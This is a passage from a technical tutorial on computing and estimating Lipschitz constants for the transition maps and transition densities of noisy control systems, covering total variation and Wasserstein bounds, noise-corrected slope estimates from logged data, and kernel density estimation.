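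A forward calculation follows the distribution of the state through time and uses the next-state constant. A backward calculation starts from the safe set, computes the probability of staying in it from each earlier state, and uses the current-state constant. For a ten-step safety problem on the same partition, Soudjani and Abate obtain error bounds of 0.008 forward and 0.020 backward when a = 1.2, and 0.056 forward and 0.014 backward when a = 0.8. Most of this reversal comes from a factor of 1/a that multiplies the forward error at every step, so comparing the Lipschitz constants is not enough to choose between the two calculations.

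The next-state constant does not grow with time, because the state's density at any later step is an average of shifted copies of the noise density, and an average of curves is never steeper than the steepest one.

### Total variation

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. Devroye and Mehrabian (2018) note in *The total variation distance between high-dimensional Gaussians* that, for distributions with densities, this distance is half the area between the two density curves.

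For two Gaussians with the same covariance, the distance depends only on how many standard deviations separate their means. *Abrupt convergence for stochastic small perturbations of one dimensional dynamical systems* (2015) states the scalar version, that multiplying the means and the standard deviations by the same factor leaves the distance unchanged. *Thermalisation for Small Random Perturbations of Dynamical Systems* (2015) reduces the multidimensional case to one dimension, because only the length of the shift between the means matters after standardising the noise.

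Let r be that length. The two densities cross halfway between the means, so the event on which they disagree most is that the next state falls on one particular side of the midpoint. The distance is therefore Φ(r/2) − Φ(−r/2), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z. As a function of r this curve is steepest at zero, where its slope is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. The constant for state coordinate j is then

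Lⱼ = max ‖Σ^(-1/2) ∂m/∂xⱼ‖ / √(2π).

The same formula works for nonlinear systems. Zhang and Soudjani use a bistable switch with two states, Gaussian noise of variance 0.1 in each coordinate, and the noise-free map

x₁ → 0.935x₁ + 0.05x₂

x₂ → 0.9875x₂ + 0.05x₁²/(1 + x₁²).

The slope of x₁²/(1 + x₁²) never exceeds 0.65, so the derivative with respect to x₁ is at most (0.935, 0.0325), with length 0.936. The derivative with respect to x₂ is (0.05, 0.9875), with length 0.989. Dividing these lengths by the standard deviation, 0.316, and by √(2π) gives total variation constants of 1.18 and 1.25. The corresponding density constants are 2.86 and 3.02.

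Σ^(-1/2) divides each displacement by the noise in that direction, so the total variation constant stays the same when the next state is expressed in kilometres instead of metres, although the density constant changes. The matrix also accounts for correlation, and ignoring correlation can make the constant too small. If two noise components have equal variance and a correlation of 0.9, a shift in one coordinate alone is easier to detect than the individual variances suggest, and the constant is 2.3 times the value for independent noise.

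For other scalar noise with a single peak, the total variation constant is the sensitivity of m times the height of the peak. In general, the constant is the sensitivity times half the total rise and fall of the noise density, and a single-peaked density rises from zero to its peak and falls back to zero. The peak height is 1/(πγ) for Cauchy noise with scale γ and 1/h for uniform noise on an interval of width h. The uniform density has a finite total variation constant but no finite density constant, because it jumps at both ends of the interval.

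Total variation distance also does not compound over time. Suppose two copies of a system start at different states with the same first input, and the same controller then chooses every later input from the current state. After the first step, the same random rule acts on both distributions, so the distance between them cannot grow, even if the controller is discontinuous. For the unstable system x → 1.2x + w with σ = 0.1, the constant is 4.79 after one step and 2.68 after ten, although two trajectories with identical noise move apart by a factor of 6.2 over those ten steps. The constant falls because the instability amplifies the early noise along with the initial gap, and each step adds fresh noise.

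### The constant for the control input

The bound for the control input uses the derivative of m with respect to u instead of the state. In a control-affine system, this derivative is the input matrix B of the one-step map, which may vary with the state. The total variation constant for input l is the largest value of ‖Σ^(-1/2)bₗ‖/√(2π) over the allowed states, where bₗ is column l of B.

This example covers only the cart's speed, with a time step of 0.1 seconds. One unit of acceleration changes the next speed by B = 0.1, and the gusts have σ = 0.05. For this input, the constant is 0.1/(0.05 × 2.507) = 0.798 and the density constant is 0.1 × 0.242/0.0025 = 9.68.

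| Change in input | Shift in standard deviations | Exact total variation | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.383 | 0.399 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.683 | 0.798 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.954 | 1.596 |

The bound is nearly exact for small changes but exceeds 1, the largest possible distance, once the means differ by more than 2.5 standard deviations. For large changes, the exact expression with Φ is just as easy to compute.

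*Fast Convergence of Policy Regret in Learning Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) derives an input constant for a system without a smooth transition map. Random arrivals add to a stored amount, the controller removes an amount a, and the result cannot fall below zero or exceed a capacity. These limits put positive probability on exactly zero and exactly full, so the next state has no density. The total variation constant in a is still no larger than without the limits. This is because changing a only shifts the noise before the limits apply, and applying the same function to two random quantities cannot increase the total variation distance between them.

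The same argument applies to the cart that rebounds from a wall, whose transition map has no Lipschitz constant. Suppose a gust first displaces the cart by a Gaussian distance with a standard deviation of 0.05 metres, and the cart then moves towards the wall at 10 metres per second. Two starting positions 2 millimetres apart can still lead to very different velocities, but the probability of any event differs between them by at most 0.002/(0.05 × 2.507) = 0.016. The noise has to act before the impact, because a gust of a few centimetres per second that arrives after the rebound leaves the two velocity distributions almost entirely separate.

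### Wasserstein and kernel-embedding constants

The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance over which probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. Under additive noise, we can pair each outcome from state x with the outcome from x′ that has the same noise, so every pair is exactly ‖m(x, u) − m(x′, u)‖ apart. No other pairing has a smaller average distance, because the means of the two distributions are also that far apart. So the Wasserstein constant equals the Lipschitz constant of m and does not depend on the noise. For the cart's input, it is 0.1.

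In *Data-Driven Control via Conditional Mean Embeddings*, Gracia and Lahijanian (2025) use a related distance, the maximum mean discrepancy, to learn the transitions of an unknown system from data. They choose a kernel, a function that scores how similar two states are, and represent each distribution by the average of the kernel functions centred at its possible outcomes. The distance between two distributions is the norm of the difference between these averages. Their kernel is σ_f² exp(−‖x − x′‖²/(2σ_l²)), where σ_f sets its height and σ_l its width.

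Moving one outcome by a distance s moves its kernel function by at most (σ_f/σ_l)s. The discrepancy is therefore at most σ_f/σ_l times the Wasserstein distance, and its Lipschitz constant is at most Lσ_f/σ_l, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics for each fixed value of the noise. The printed lemma has σ_f in both the numerator and the denominator, but its proof gives σ_f/σ_l.

The engineer chooses the kernel and its width σ_l, so this constant depends on both the system and the learning method. With σ_f = 1 and σ_l = 0.1, the cart's input has a kernel-embedding constant of 0.1 × 10 = 1. The bound ignores the smoothing effect of the noise. For scalar Gaussian noise, a direct calculation replaces σ_f/σ_l with σ_f√σ_l/(σ_l² + 2σ²)^(3/4), which lowers the cart's constant to 0.74.

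### Matching the constant to the guarantee

| Constant | Formula for a positive scalar B | Value at σ = 0.05 | Value at σ = 0.025 | What it limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density | B/(σ²√(2πe)) | 9.68 | 38.7 | The density at one next state |
| Total variation | B/(σ√(2π)) | 0.798 | 1.60 | The probability of any event |
| Wasserstein | B | 0.1 | 0.1 | The expected value of a Lipschitz cost |
| Kernel embedding | Bσ_f/σ_l | 1 | 1 | The expected value of a function built from the kernel |

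The density constant bounds the change in density at each point, so bounding the change in the probability of entering an unsafe set requires multiplying the constant by the set's volume, as Zhang and Soudjani do in their error bound. The total variation constant bounds the change in probability directly, without the volume. For a cube-shaped set and independent Gaussian noise with equal variance in each coordinate, the density bound is tighter when the cube's side is shorter than about two standard deviations. For larger cubes, the total variation bound is tighter, and the density bound can exceed 1 even for a small displacement.

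The Wasserstein constant suits guarantees on average cost. If the cost changes by at most K per unit of distance, its expected value changes by at most K times the Wasserstein distance. This rule does not cover probabilities of events, because the function that equals 1 inside a set and 0 outside it jumps at the boundary. Kernel embeddings have the same difficulty because, as Gracia and Lahijanian point out, no function built from a continuous kernel can approximate such a jump uniformly. For safety and reachability guarantees, Gracia and Lahijanian build a finite abstraction that allows, for each cell and input, a set of next-state distributions large enough to cover the learning and discretisation errors.

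Total variation is unsuitable for some comparisons between a system and its finite model. A finite model puts all its probability on finitely many points, to which a distribution with a density gives probability zero. Demirci, Kara and Yüksel (2025) observe in *Sensitivity to Information Channel and Model Perturbations in Partially Observable Stochastic Control* that the total variation distance between the two therefore stays at its maximum, no matter how fine the grid is. The Wasserstein distance, however, is at most (θ + 1) times the largest cell diameter, where θ is the system's Wasserstein constant.

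A controller that receives only noisy measurements acts on a belief, a probability distribution over the possible current states. Demirci and colleagues give two Lipschitz constants for the way beliefs evolve. If the system has total variation constant α, the belief constant is αD(3 − 2δ)/2, where D is the diameter of the state space and δ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the measurement distributions of different states overlap. Their alternative is θ + 3θL_Q·D/2, which requires a Wasserstein constant θ below 1 and a total variation constant L_Q for the measurements. This second formula allows zero process noise because the measurement noise provides the overlap.

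Demirci and colleagues measure total variation on a scale from 0 to 2, so an engineer has to double the constants in this section before using them in either formula. With D = 1, δ = 0 and a constant of 0.5 on the usual scale, the correct belief constant is 1.5. Without the doubling, the engineer would get 0.75 and wrongly conclude that errors in the belief shrink at every step.

### Noise that depends on the state

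Gusts often grow with speed, so changing the current state can change the spread of the next state as well as its centre. The density formula of Soudjani and Abate covers this case if the noise can be recovered from the current and next states. The transition density is then the noise density at the recovered value, times a determinant that accounts for stretching. Both factors can vary with the current state and contribute to the transition density's Lipschitz constant.

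For a scalar system with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ(x), differentiating the density and integrating the absolute value gives a total variation constant of at most

max (0.399|m′(x)| + 0.484|σ′(x)|)/σ(x).

If σ is a tenth of the speed and m′ = 1, the constant is 4.47 for speeds of at least 1 metre per second. It grows without bound as the minimum allowed speed approaches zero, where the noise vanishes. *Sufficient and Necessary Continuous Barrier-like Conditions for Discrete-Time Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification* (2026) states the corresponding condition in several dimensions. When a matrix B(x) multiplies the noise, the transition density stays bounded if the noise density is bounded and the inverse of B(x) is uniformly bounded.

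With several dimensions, a general inequality avoids the integral. *Statistical Inference for Policy Evaluation with Temporal Difference Learning* (2024) quotes it from the work of Devroye and Mehrabian: two Gaussians with the same mean and covariances Λ₁ and Λ₂ have total variation distance at most

(3/2)‖Λ₁^(-1/2) Λ₂ Λ₁^(-1/2) − I‖_F,

where the last norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. By the triangle inequality, we can add this to the bound for the shift in the mean. The price is some looseness. If a scalar standard deviation grows by 1 per cent, the inequality gives 0.03, while the true distance is about 0.005.

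### Faint and missing noise

The density constant grows fastest as the noise decreases. In d dimensions, if every coordinate has the same standard deviation σ, the constant is proportional to 1/σ^(d+1), so halving σ multiplies it by 4 in one dimension, 8 in two and 128 in six. The total variation constant doubles in each case. Without noise, two different starting states usually lead to two different outcomes. The total variation distance between these outcomes is 1 however close they are, while their Wasserstein distance is the distance between them. A system with very little noise is therefore easier to handle with the worst-case constant of its transition map.

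The same failure occurs if even one coordinate has no noise. If gusts act only on the cart's speed, its next position follows exactly from its current position, speed and input. Two states that differ only by a millimetre in position then have no next state in common under the same input, and the total variation distance is 1. The matrix Σ has no inverse, so the formulas do not apply. The constant for the input fails too, because an acceleration of u over 0.1 seconds moves the cart by 0.005u metres, so different inputs lead to different next positions.

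Looking two steps ahead can restore a finite constant, because the first gust changes the speed, which then changes the position. With the two inputs fixed in advance and σ = 0.05, the two-step total variation constants are 113 per metre of position and 17.8 per metre per second of speed. The position constant is hardly useful, because a displacement of 9 millimetres already brings the bound to 1.

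### Overestimated noise

Overestimating the noise makes the density and total variation constants too small, which is unsafe, even though assuming too large a disturbance is cautious in worst-case control. If the engineer assumes σ = 0.05 for the cart when the true value is 0.025, the total variation constant is half its correct value and the density constant is a quarter.

Measurement noise easily causes this mistake. Suppose the gusts have a standard deviation of 0.03, and independent sensor errors with a standard deviation of 0.04 also contribute to the differences between recorded and predicted speeds. The differences then have a standard deviation of 0.05. An engineer who attributes the full 0.05 to gusts computes a total variation constant for the input of 0.798 instead of 1.33, and a density constant of 9.7 instead of 26.9.

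The constants also depend on the shape of the noise distribution, so a correct standard deviation is not enough. Laplace noise has a sharper peak than Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation, so its total variation constant is 1.8 times as large and its density constant 4.1 times as large. *Fast Convergence of Policy Regret in Learning Stochastic Optimal Control* warns of a more extreme case, where the noise takes a single value with positive probability. If the air is perfectly still in 10 per cent of the steps, even the smallest change in the input changes the probability of some event by at least 0.1, so no finite constant exists.

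The safe approach is to use a lower bound on the noise. For Gaussian noise, any covariance matrix that does not exceed the true one in any direction gives valid constants. If the noise is a sum of independent parts and one part is Gaussian with a known covariance, the constants computed from that part alone are valid even if the other parts are unknown, because adding independent noise can only smooth the distributions further.

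## Estimating the constants from recorded transitions

An engineer who has neither the equations of motion nor the noise distribution may still have a log of the machine's transitions, each consisting of a state, a control input and the next state. To get from the slopes in this log to the upper bound on the Lipschitz constant required for a certificate, the engineer must also assume something about how the system behaves between the recorded states.

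### The largest slope

The simplest estimate is the largest slope between any two records. For one output component, this is the maximum of |yⱼ − yₖ|/‖xⱼ − xₖ‖ over all pairs. With exact data, no slope can exceed the true constant, so the estimate approaches it from below as the log grows.

Noise breaks this property. Suppose a function has slope 2 everywhere, each recorded output is wrong by up to 0.1, and two recorded states are 0.05 apart. The true outputs differ by 0.1, but errors in opposite directions can raise the recorded difference to 0.3, which gives an estimated slope of 6. At a distance of 0.01, the estimate can reach 22. More data make the problem worse because a larger log contains closer pairs, and dividing the same error by a smaller distance gives a larger slope.

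Jin, Khajenejad and Yong (2020), in *Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction*, correct the slope for noise with known bounds, extending an earlier estimator by Calliess. For each output component they compute

L̂ = max over pairs of (|ỹⱼ − ỹₖ| − 2ε) / (‖x̃ⱼ − x̃ₖ‖ + 2εₛ),

or zero if every ratio is negative. The tildes mark recorded values, ε bounds the error in the output, and εₛ bounds the length of the error in the recorded state. In the example, if the states are exact, the corrected slope is at most (0.3 − 0.2)/0.05 = 2.

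The corrected slope never exceeds the true constant L. The two output errors add at most 2ε to the true difference, and the two state errors change the distance by at most 2εₛ, so

|ỹⱼ − ỹₖ| ≤ L‖xⱼ − xₖ‖ + 2ε ≤ L(‖x̃ⱼ − x̃ₖ‖ + 2εₛ) + 2ε.

Subtracting 2ε and dividing by the bracket shows that every ratio is at most L.

This proof requires ε to cover process noise as well as measurement noise, since both affect the recorded next state. The printed formula subtracts only the measurement noise, although the model of Jin and colleagues contains both. If the error of 0.1 in the example is half process noise and half measurement noise, the printed formula can give (0.3 − 0.1)/0.05 = 4, twice the true constant.

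Too large a noise bound lowers the estimate. Suppose the function is the sine, whose Lipschitz constant is 1, and the data are exact, but the engineer allows for errors of 0.1. The largest corrected slope is then 0.78, from two points about 1.36 apart. More data cannot raise this value.

### What a sample size guarantees

Jin and colleagues also give a sample-size guarantee. If an engineer draws N ≥ (1/η) ln(1/δ) pairs independently from some distribution, then with probability at least 1 − δ, a new pair from the same distribution has a probability of less than η of exceeding the estimate. The argument uses the slope s that a random pair exceeds with probability η. The estimate can fall below s only if all N pairs do, which has probability (1 − η)ᴺ ≤ e^(−ηN). For η = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, the formula requires 691 pairs.

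The pairs must be independent, which rules out most pairs in an ordinary log. A hundred transitions form 4,950 pairs, but at most 50 can be chosen without reusing a transition. Successive transitions along one trajectory also depend on each other, so the 691 pairs require 1,382 independently drawn transitions.

Jin and colleagues' guarantee limits how often pairs exceed the estimate but not by how much, so it does not support their conclusion that the estimate is close to the true constant with high probability. For example, suppose a function on the interval from 0 to 1 is zero except for a tent-shaped spike 0.001 wide, whose sides have slope 1,000. In about 99.8 per cent of random pairs, both points miss the spike, so an estimate of zero meets the 1 per cent criterion even though the true constant is 1,000.

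### Why data alone give no upper bound

We can hide a spike like this in any finite log. Take a function f with constant L that fits every record exactly, and choose a state c that is not in the log. Let r be the distance from c to the nearest record, and add to f the term

s · max(0, r − ‖x − c‖).

This term is zero at every record, so the new function fits the data as well as f does. Near c, it has slopes of at least s − L, and we can make s as large as we like. The log therefore gives no upper bound on the constant.

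Keslin (2026), in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound*, likewise observes that no upper bound is possible unless every point has been sampled. *Functions with average smoothness* (2020) points out that a single pair of points can make the constant arbitrarily large even if the function is nearly flat elsewhere, and it replaces the constant with an average. An average helps predict how hard a function is to learn, but it cannot support a worst-case guarantee, because a trajectory may pass through the steep part. Real machines can have steep parts like this. A cart's wheel may catch on a rail joint a few millimetres wide, which a log with one record per centimetre could miss.

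### Using a bound on the second derivative

A spike needs a sharp change of slope, so a limit on how fast the slope can change rules out narrow, steep spikes. Suppose a function of one variable has a second derivative of at most M in absolute value, and the engineer measures it at two points a distance h apart, with errors of at most ε. The slope at any point between them differs from the average slope by at most Mh/2, because the slope changes by at most M per unit and the worst-placed point, at one end, is on average h/2 from the others. The measurement errors change the average slope by at most 2ε/h. Every slope in the interval therefore satisfies

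|f′| ≤ |ỹ₂ − ỹ₁|/h + 2ε/h + Mh/2.

If the intervals cover the whole region, the largest right-hand side is a proven upper bound on the Lipschitz constant.

As the spacing h increases, one allowance shrinks and the other grows. Setting the derivative of their sum to zero gives the best spacing, h = 2√(ε/M). Each allowance then equals √(εM), for a total of 2√(εM). For ε = 0.01 and M = 1, the best spacing and the total are both 0.2.

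| Spacing h | Noise allowance 2ε/h | Curvature allowance Mh/2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

When records are 0.02 apart, it is better to compare each record with the tenth after it than with the next one. The measured slope can itself be too high by as much as 2ε/h, so at the best spacing the bound exceeds the true constant by at most 0.3. Halving the total allowance requires measurements four times as accurate.

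The value of M has to come from outside the log, because the second derivative, like the slope, can spike between recorded points. It often comes from physical knowledge. For example, the slope of the cart's drag term, 0.01·v·|v|, never changes by more than 0.02 per metre per second. If the engineer knows this and can measure the drag deceleration to within 0.01, fifteen evenly spaced speeds from 0 to 20 metres per second are enough to give a bound between 0.400 and 0.428, depending on the measurement errors. The true constant is 0.4.

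The method needs many measurements in several dimensions because they have to cover the whole region. A grid with six values for each of six state coordinates already has 46,656 points.

### Kernelized Lipschitz estimation

Several statistical methods try to estimate the constant without a known M. In *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation*, the slopes between pairs of records are treated as random draws from a distribution whose upper end is the true constant. The algorithm estimates where that distribution ends:

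1. Compute the slope between every pair of records, separately for each output component.
2. Centre a small bump, called a kernel, on each slope, and average the bumps to obtain a smooth density curve.
3. Choose a small threshold β, and return the largest slope at which the curve is still at least β high.

The smoothing spreads some of the density beyond the largest recorded slope, so the estimate can exceed that slope. The size of the excess depends on the width of the bumps and on β, neither of which contains information about the states missing from the log.

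The paper's probability result assumes that the function is twice continuously differentiable, that the samples are uniformly random, and that the region they span contains a point where the function is as steep as it is anywhere. For n samples of a function of q variables and any sufficiently small δ, some pair then has a slope of at least (1 − δ)L − Cδ with probability at least

1 − 3 exp(−nκδ^(2q−1)).

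Here κ depends on q, and C depends on how strongly the function curves. The proof relies on two samples close to the steepest point, one uphill and one downhill, each inside a narrow cone around the steepest direction. The slope between two such samples is almost L. Each cone has a volume proportional to δ^(2q−1), so halving δ at the same confidence multiplies the number of samples needed by 2 for one variable, by 8 for two and by 2,048 for six.

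This result shows that the largest slope approaches the true constant from below, but not that the smoothed estimate lies above that constant. If we knew C and κ, we could rearrange the inequality into the upper bound L ≤ (ℓ + Cδ)/(1 − δ), where ℓ is the largest slope, and this bound would hold with a stated probability. But finding C requires a bound on the second derivatives, so we would still need M.

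The experiments are more encouraging than the theorem. They cover five noiseless functions of one variable, with 100 or 500 samples, two values of β and 100 runs for each setting. Every estimate was above the true constant, and the averages were 0.5 to 15 per cent too high. For a simulated pendulum with 50 samples from ten starting states, *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* reports estimates of 12.29, 11.51 and 11.14 for β = 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 respectively, against a true constant of 11.04. These functions are smooth or simple and the samples are dense, so the results give little indication of how the method would perform on noisy data in six dimensions.

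### Estimates that converge

An estimator is consistent if it converges to the true constant as the amount of data grows. In *On the Sample Complexity of Lipschitz Constant Estimation*, Huang, Roberts and Calliess (2023) prove lower bounds on the number of samples needed, with and without noise. They also propose a consistent estimator based on least-squares regression, which is faster than earlier consistent methods and needs little prior knowledge of the function or the noise. Consistency does not ensure that an estimate from a finite log is high enough for a robustness guarantee.

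With exact data, rounding up can make an estimate that converges from below eventually valid. *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (2017) chooses the estimate from a fixed grid of candidate constants. Suppose the candidates are 1, 2, 4 and 8, and the true constant is 3. Once any pair has a slope above 2, rounding up gives 4, which is valid from then on. If a random pair has such a slope with probability p, then t independent samples contain at least ⌊t/2⌋ independent pairs, and the probability that none of these pairs has such a slope is (1 − p)^⌊t/2⌋. For p = 0.01, 918 samples bring this probability below 1 per cent. However, p depends on the unknown function and can be tiny if the function has a narrow spike.

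### Noise without a bound

Gaussian noise is unbounded, so the correction for bounded noise does not apply directly. Among 1,000 independent errors, the probability that at least one exceeds three standard deviations in magnitude is 93 per cent. To cover all 1,000 errors with 99 per cent probability, the bound must be about 4.4 standard deviations. The corrected slope is then below the true constant with at least 99 per cent probability.

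Averaging greatly reduces the error in the estimated slopes. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the log has 1,000 evenly spaced records between 0 and 10. The slope between neighbouring records has a standard error of 14, too large for the slope to be useful. Dividing the range into 20 windows and fitting a straight line to the 50 records in each reduces the standard error of each slope to 0.098. An allowance of 0.34 then covers the noise in all 20 slopes with 99 per cent probability. If M = 1, another 0.25 covers the change of slope within a window. The largest fitted slope plus 0.59 is therefore an upper bound on the constant with 99 per cent probability.

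Keslin handles Gaussian noise of unknown variance by repeating the measurement at each sample point at least four times. For any candidate function, the method divides the distance between the function and the average measurement at each point by the standard error of that average, then adds up the results. The distribution of this sum is known for the true function, which gives a cutoff that the true function's sum exceeds with probability α. The estimate is the smallest Lipschitz constant for which some function's sum stays within the cutoff. It is at most the true constant with probability at least 1 − α, and Keslin proves that it is consistent.

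Keslin suggests raising α so that the estimate exceeds the true constant more often. This does not produce a reliable upper bound, because α controls only the error caused by noise. As the noise shrinks, the estimate approaches the largest slope between the sample points whatever the value of α, so it misses a spike between those points.

### Estimating a sensitivity matrix

The most direct way to estimate a sensitivity matrix is to change one coordinate at a time. This requires a simulator or a machine that can return to a chosen state. The engineer runs one step from a base state, then repeats it with coordinate j shifted by h and everything else unchanged. The change in output component i, divided by h, is a lower bound on entry (i, j), and the estimate is the largest such value over many base states. The lunar lander has six states and three inputs, so ten runs from each base state cover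 all 54 entries.

The second-derivative allowance also applies here. If no partial derivative changes by more than M per unit of distance, the measured slope plus 2ε/h + Mh/2 bounds the entry at the base state. Adding M times the distance to the nearest base state extends the bound to the rest of the region.

In an ordinary log, many coordinates change at once, and linear programming can look for a matrix that explains all the changes together. For output component i, the program minimises a weighted sum of the entries Lᵢⱼ, none of which may be negative, subject to

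Σⱼ Lᵢⱼ(|x̃ⱼ − x̃′ⱼ| + 2εⱼ) ≥ |ỹᵢ − ỹ′ᵢ| − 2ε

for every pair of records, where εⱼ bounds the error in coordinate j. The inputs enter as additional coordinates. A log of 1,000 transitions gives 499,500 constraints for each output component.

The program usually has many minimal solutions, meaning that no entry can be lowered without breaking a constraint. Suppose a cart's log contains two informative, noise-free pairs. One pair differs by 1 metre in position and 2 metres per second in speed, the other by 2 metres and 1 metre per second, and in both the acceleration changes by 4. If a is the entry for position and b the entry for speed, the constraints are a + 2b ≥ 4 and 2a + b ≥ 4. The minimal solutions are the points on the line segments from (4, 0) to (4/3, 4/3) and from (4/3, 4/3) to (0, 4). With equal weights the program returns (4/3, 4/3), but if position has three times the weight of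 speed, it returns (0, 4). Changing the units has the same effect as changing the weights, so the answer can depend on whether the log is in metres or kilometres.

If the engineer knows that position has no effect on the acceleration, a must be zero, and b must then be at least 4 to satisfy the second pair, so the only minimal solution is (0, 4). Without this knowledge, the equal-weight solution would underestimate the effect of speed by a factor of three. The true matrix satisfies every constraint, so the minimum weighted sum is never above the weighted sum of the true entries, but an individual entry can be too high or too low.

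Known zeros help especially with the lander, because each row of its state matrix has at most one nonzero entry. For pairs with the same input, the program therefore reduces to finding the largest slope in a single coordinate. These zeros should come from the machine's structure. *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* instead infers them from data, with a statistical method that scores how much each variable helps to predict the output. In the pendulum example, this method correctly finds that the unknown term depends only on the angle. But it can also mistake a coordinate for irrelevant because that coordinate hardly varies in the log.

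Feedback control also makes the constants harder to estimate because the input depends on the state. Take the system ẋ = x + u with the feedback u = −3x. When two recorded states differ by d, the inputs differ by 3d but the rates of change differ by only 2d, because the effects of the state and the input partly cancel. The program therefore requires only Lˣ + 3Lᵘ ≥ 2, and with equal weights it returns Lˣ = 0 and Lᵘ = 2/3, although both true constants are 1. The engineer can separate the two effects by adding small random changes to the input while recording the log. If the effect of the input is already known, the engineer can instead subtract it from the data and estimate only the state constant.

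### Growth bounds from trajectories

We can estimate a growth bound, the box around all the trajectories from one cell, by running pairs of trajectories under the same input and comparing their initial and final gaps. The linear program above then gives a separate matrix for each input. Because this approach uses only the final gaps, it benefits from stable dynamics without requiring signed derivatives. For the system ẋ = −2x, a gap of 0.1 shrinks to 0.0135 after one second, and we can measure this shrinkage directly from the data.

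The result is still only a lower bound, but a loose Lipschitz constant is enough to correct it. Suppose the engineer can prove only that gaps grow by a factor of at most 7.39 over the second, the value obtained by replacing −2 with its absolute value. For a cell with half-width 0.1, this bounds the final half-width by 0.739. If the engineer then runs ten trajectories from evenly spaced points, every start in the cell is within 0.01 of one of them. The largest measured gap from the central trajectory is 0.0122. Any other trajectory ends within 7.39 × 0.01 = 0.0739 of a measured one, so the final half-width is at most 0.0122 + 0.0739 ≈ 0.086. With a hundred trajectories, the bound falls to 0.021.

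The loose constant now multiplies the distance to the nearest sample instead of the half-width of the cell, so its looseness matters less as the samples become denser. With 99 per cent probability, 149 random starts provide the same coverage as the ten evenly spaced ones. The number of trajectories again grows quickly with the dimension. With six states, ten points per coordinate require a million trajectories for each cell and input.

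### Checks before use

An engineer should test the chosen constant on records not used to estimate it. If any new pair has a corrected slope above the constant, either the constant or the noise bound is too small. If 300 independent new pairs all pass, the engineer can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of such pairs would fail, but the slope could still exceed the constant in a small region. A more demanding test is to search near the steepest known pair for a steeper one.

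Mistakes in a model are also hard to detect with a small log. Jin and colleagues tested this in a simulation of vehicles steering towards or away from the centre of a group. They used recorded data to bound the behaviour of vehicles that steer towards the centre, then checked whether 20 trajectories of vehicles steering away would contradict those bounds. With the smallest logs, none of the 20 did, even though the model was wrong. The error showed up more often with larger logs.

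The log also has to cover the states and inputs for which the guarantee will hold. If the lander's log contains only flight near hover, the estimated effect of tilt on horizontal acceleration will be about 1.62, while the true maximum over all thrusts is 9.49. Testing on more hover data would not reveal the difference. Chang and colleagues sample from the boundary of a ball around the planned trajectory, which can miss steep behaviour inside the ball. For example, the sine function has a slope of 0.665 between its endpoints at −1.5 and 1.5, but a slope of 1 at the centre.

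Nair, Bujarbaruah and Borrelli, in *Modeling of Dynamical Systems via Successive Graph Approximations*, show how much the distance from the data matters even when the constant is known. Each recorded transition limits the state that can follow any other state to a ball, and they take the overlap of all the balls. They applied this to an unmodelled damping term in a simulated pendulum. After 4,000 time steps along each of four trajectories, the overlap at a state close to the recorded data had shrunk to a single value, to the precision they report. At a state further away, the range had only halved since the first 100 steps. An engineer can compute the same overlap to find where a log needs more data.

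Many engineers multiply the largest measured slope by a safety factor. No fixed factor is safe for every function, because a spike can be steeper than any multiple of the recorded slopes, but engineers can check a particular factor against the second-derivative bound M. Suppose the largest measured slope is 2, the spacing h is 0.2 and the noise bound is 0.01. A factor of 1.5 adds 1 to the slope. Noise accounts for 0.1 of this, which leaves 0.9 for the curvature allowance Mh/2. The factor is therefore justified if the engineer can defend a value of M no greater than 9.

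Data from similar systems can also justify a margin. *Transfer Learning in Bandits with Latent Continuity* (2021) studies a learner that repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards. The learner estimates a Lipschitz constant in each of several earlier tasks, selects one of the larger estimates and adds a margin to reduce the risk of underestimating the constant in the next task. An engineer with logs from twenty carts of the same design could use this method for another cart, provided that the earlier carts ran on the same kind of track with the same kind of load.

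## Estimating the constants of an unknown transition density

Slopes between recorded transitions can be used to estimate the Lipschitz constant of a transition map but not of a transition density, because a log contains only next states drawn from the density, not its values. An engineer who knows neither the dynamics nor the noise distribution therefore has to estimate the density first and then measure how fast the estimate changes with the current state. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification of Unknown Stochastic Systems via Non-parametric Estimation*, introduced an algorithm for this and bounded its average error. Zhang and Soudjani add a test with Cauchy noise and an error bound that holds with a chosen probability. They also prove that the transition probabilities of a finite abstraction, and the guarantees computed on it, converge as the amount of data grows.

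### From samples to a density

Kernel density estimation places a small bump on each data point and averages the bumps. *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* applies it to slopes, while here the data points are the transitions themselves. The width h of the bumps is called the bandwidth.

A transition density is conditional on the current state. It equals the joint density of the current and next states divided by the density of the current state alone. Estimating both with kernels from transitions (Xᵢ, Yᵢ) gives

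f̂(y | x) = Σᵢ k(x − Xᵢ) k(y − Yᵢ) / Σᵢ k(x − Xᵢ),

where k is a Gaussian density with standard deviation h in every coordinate. This is a weighted average of bumps centred at the recorded next states. Suppose we want the density of the cart's next speed when its current speed is 10, and h = 0.2. Relative to a transition that started at exactly 10, one that started at 10.2 has a weight of 61 per cent, and one that started at 10.6 has a weight of 1 per cent.

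### The algorithm

The algorithm is the same in both papers:

1. Draw n states uniformly at random from the region of interest.
2. Run the system for one step from each state and record the next state.
3. Choose a bandwidth and build the estimate f̂.
4. For each state coordinate j, differentiate f̂ with respect to xⱼ and find the largest absolute value over all current and next states in the domain.
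5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 with fresh samples, m times in all, and average the results for each coordinate to get L̂ⱼ.
6. Return the largest L̂ⱼ.

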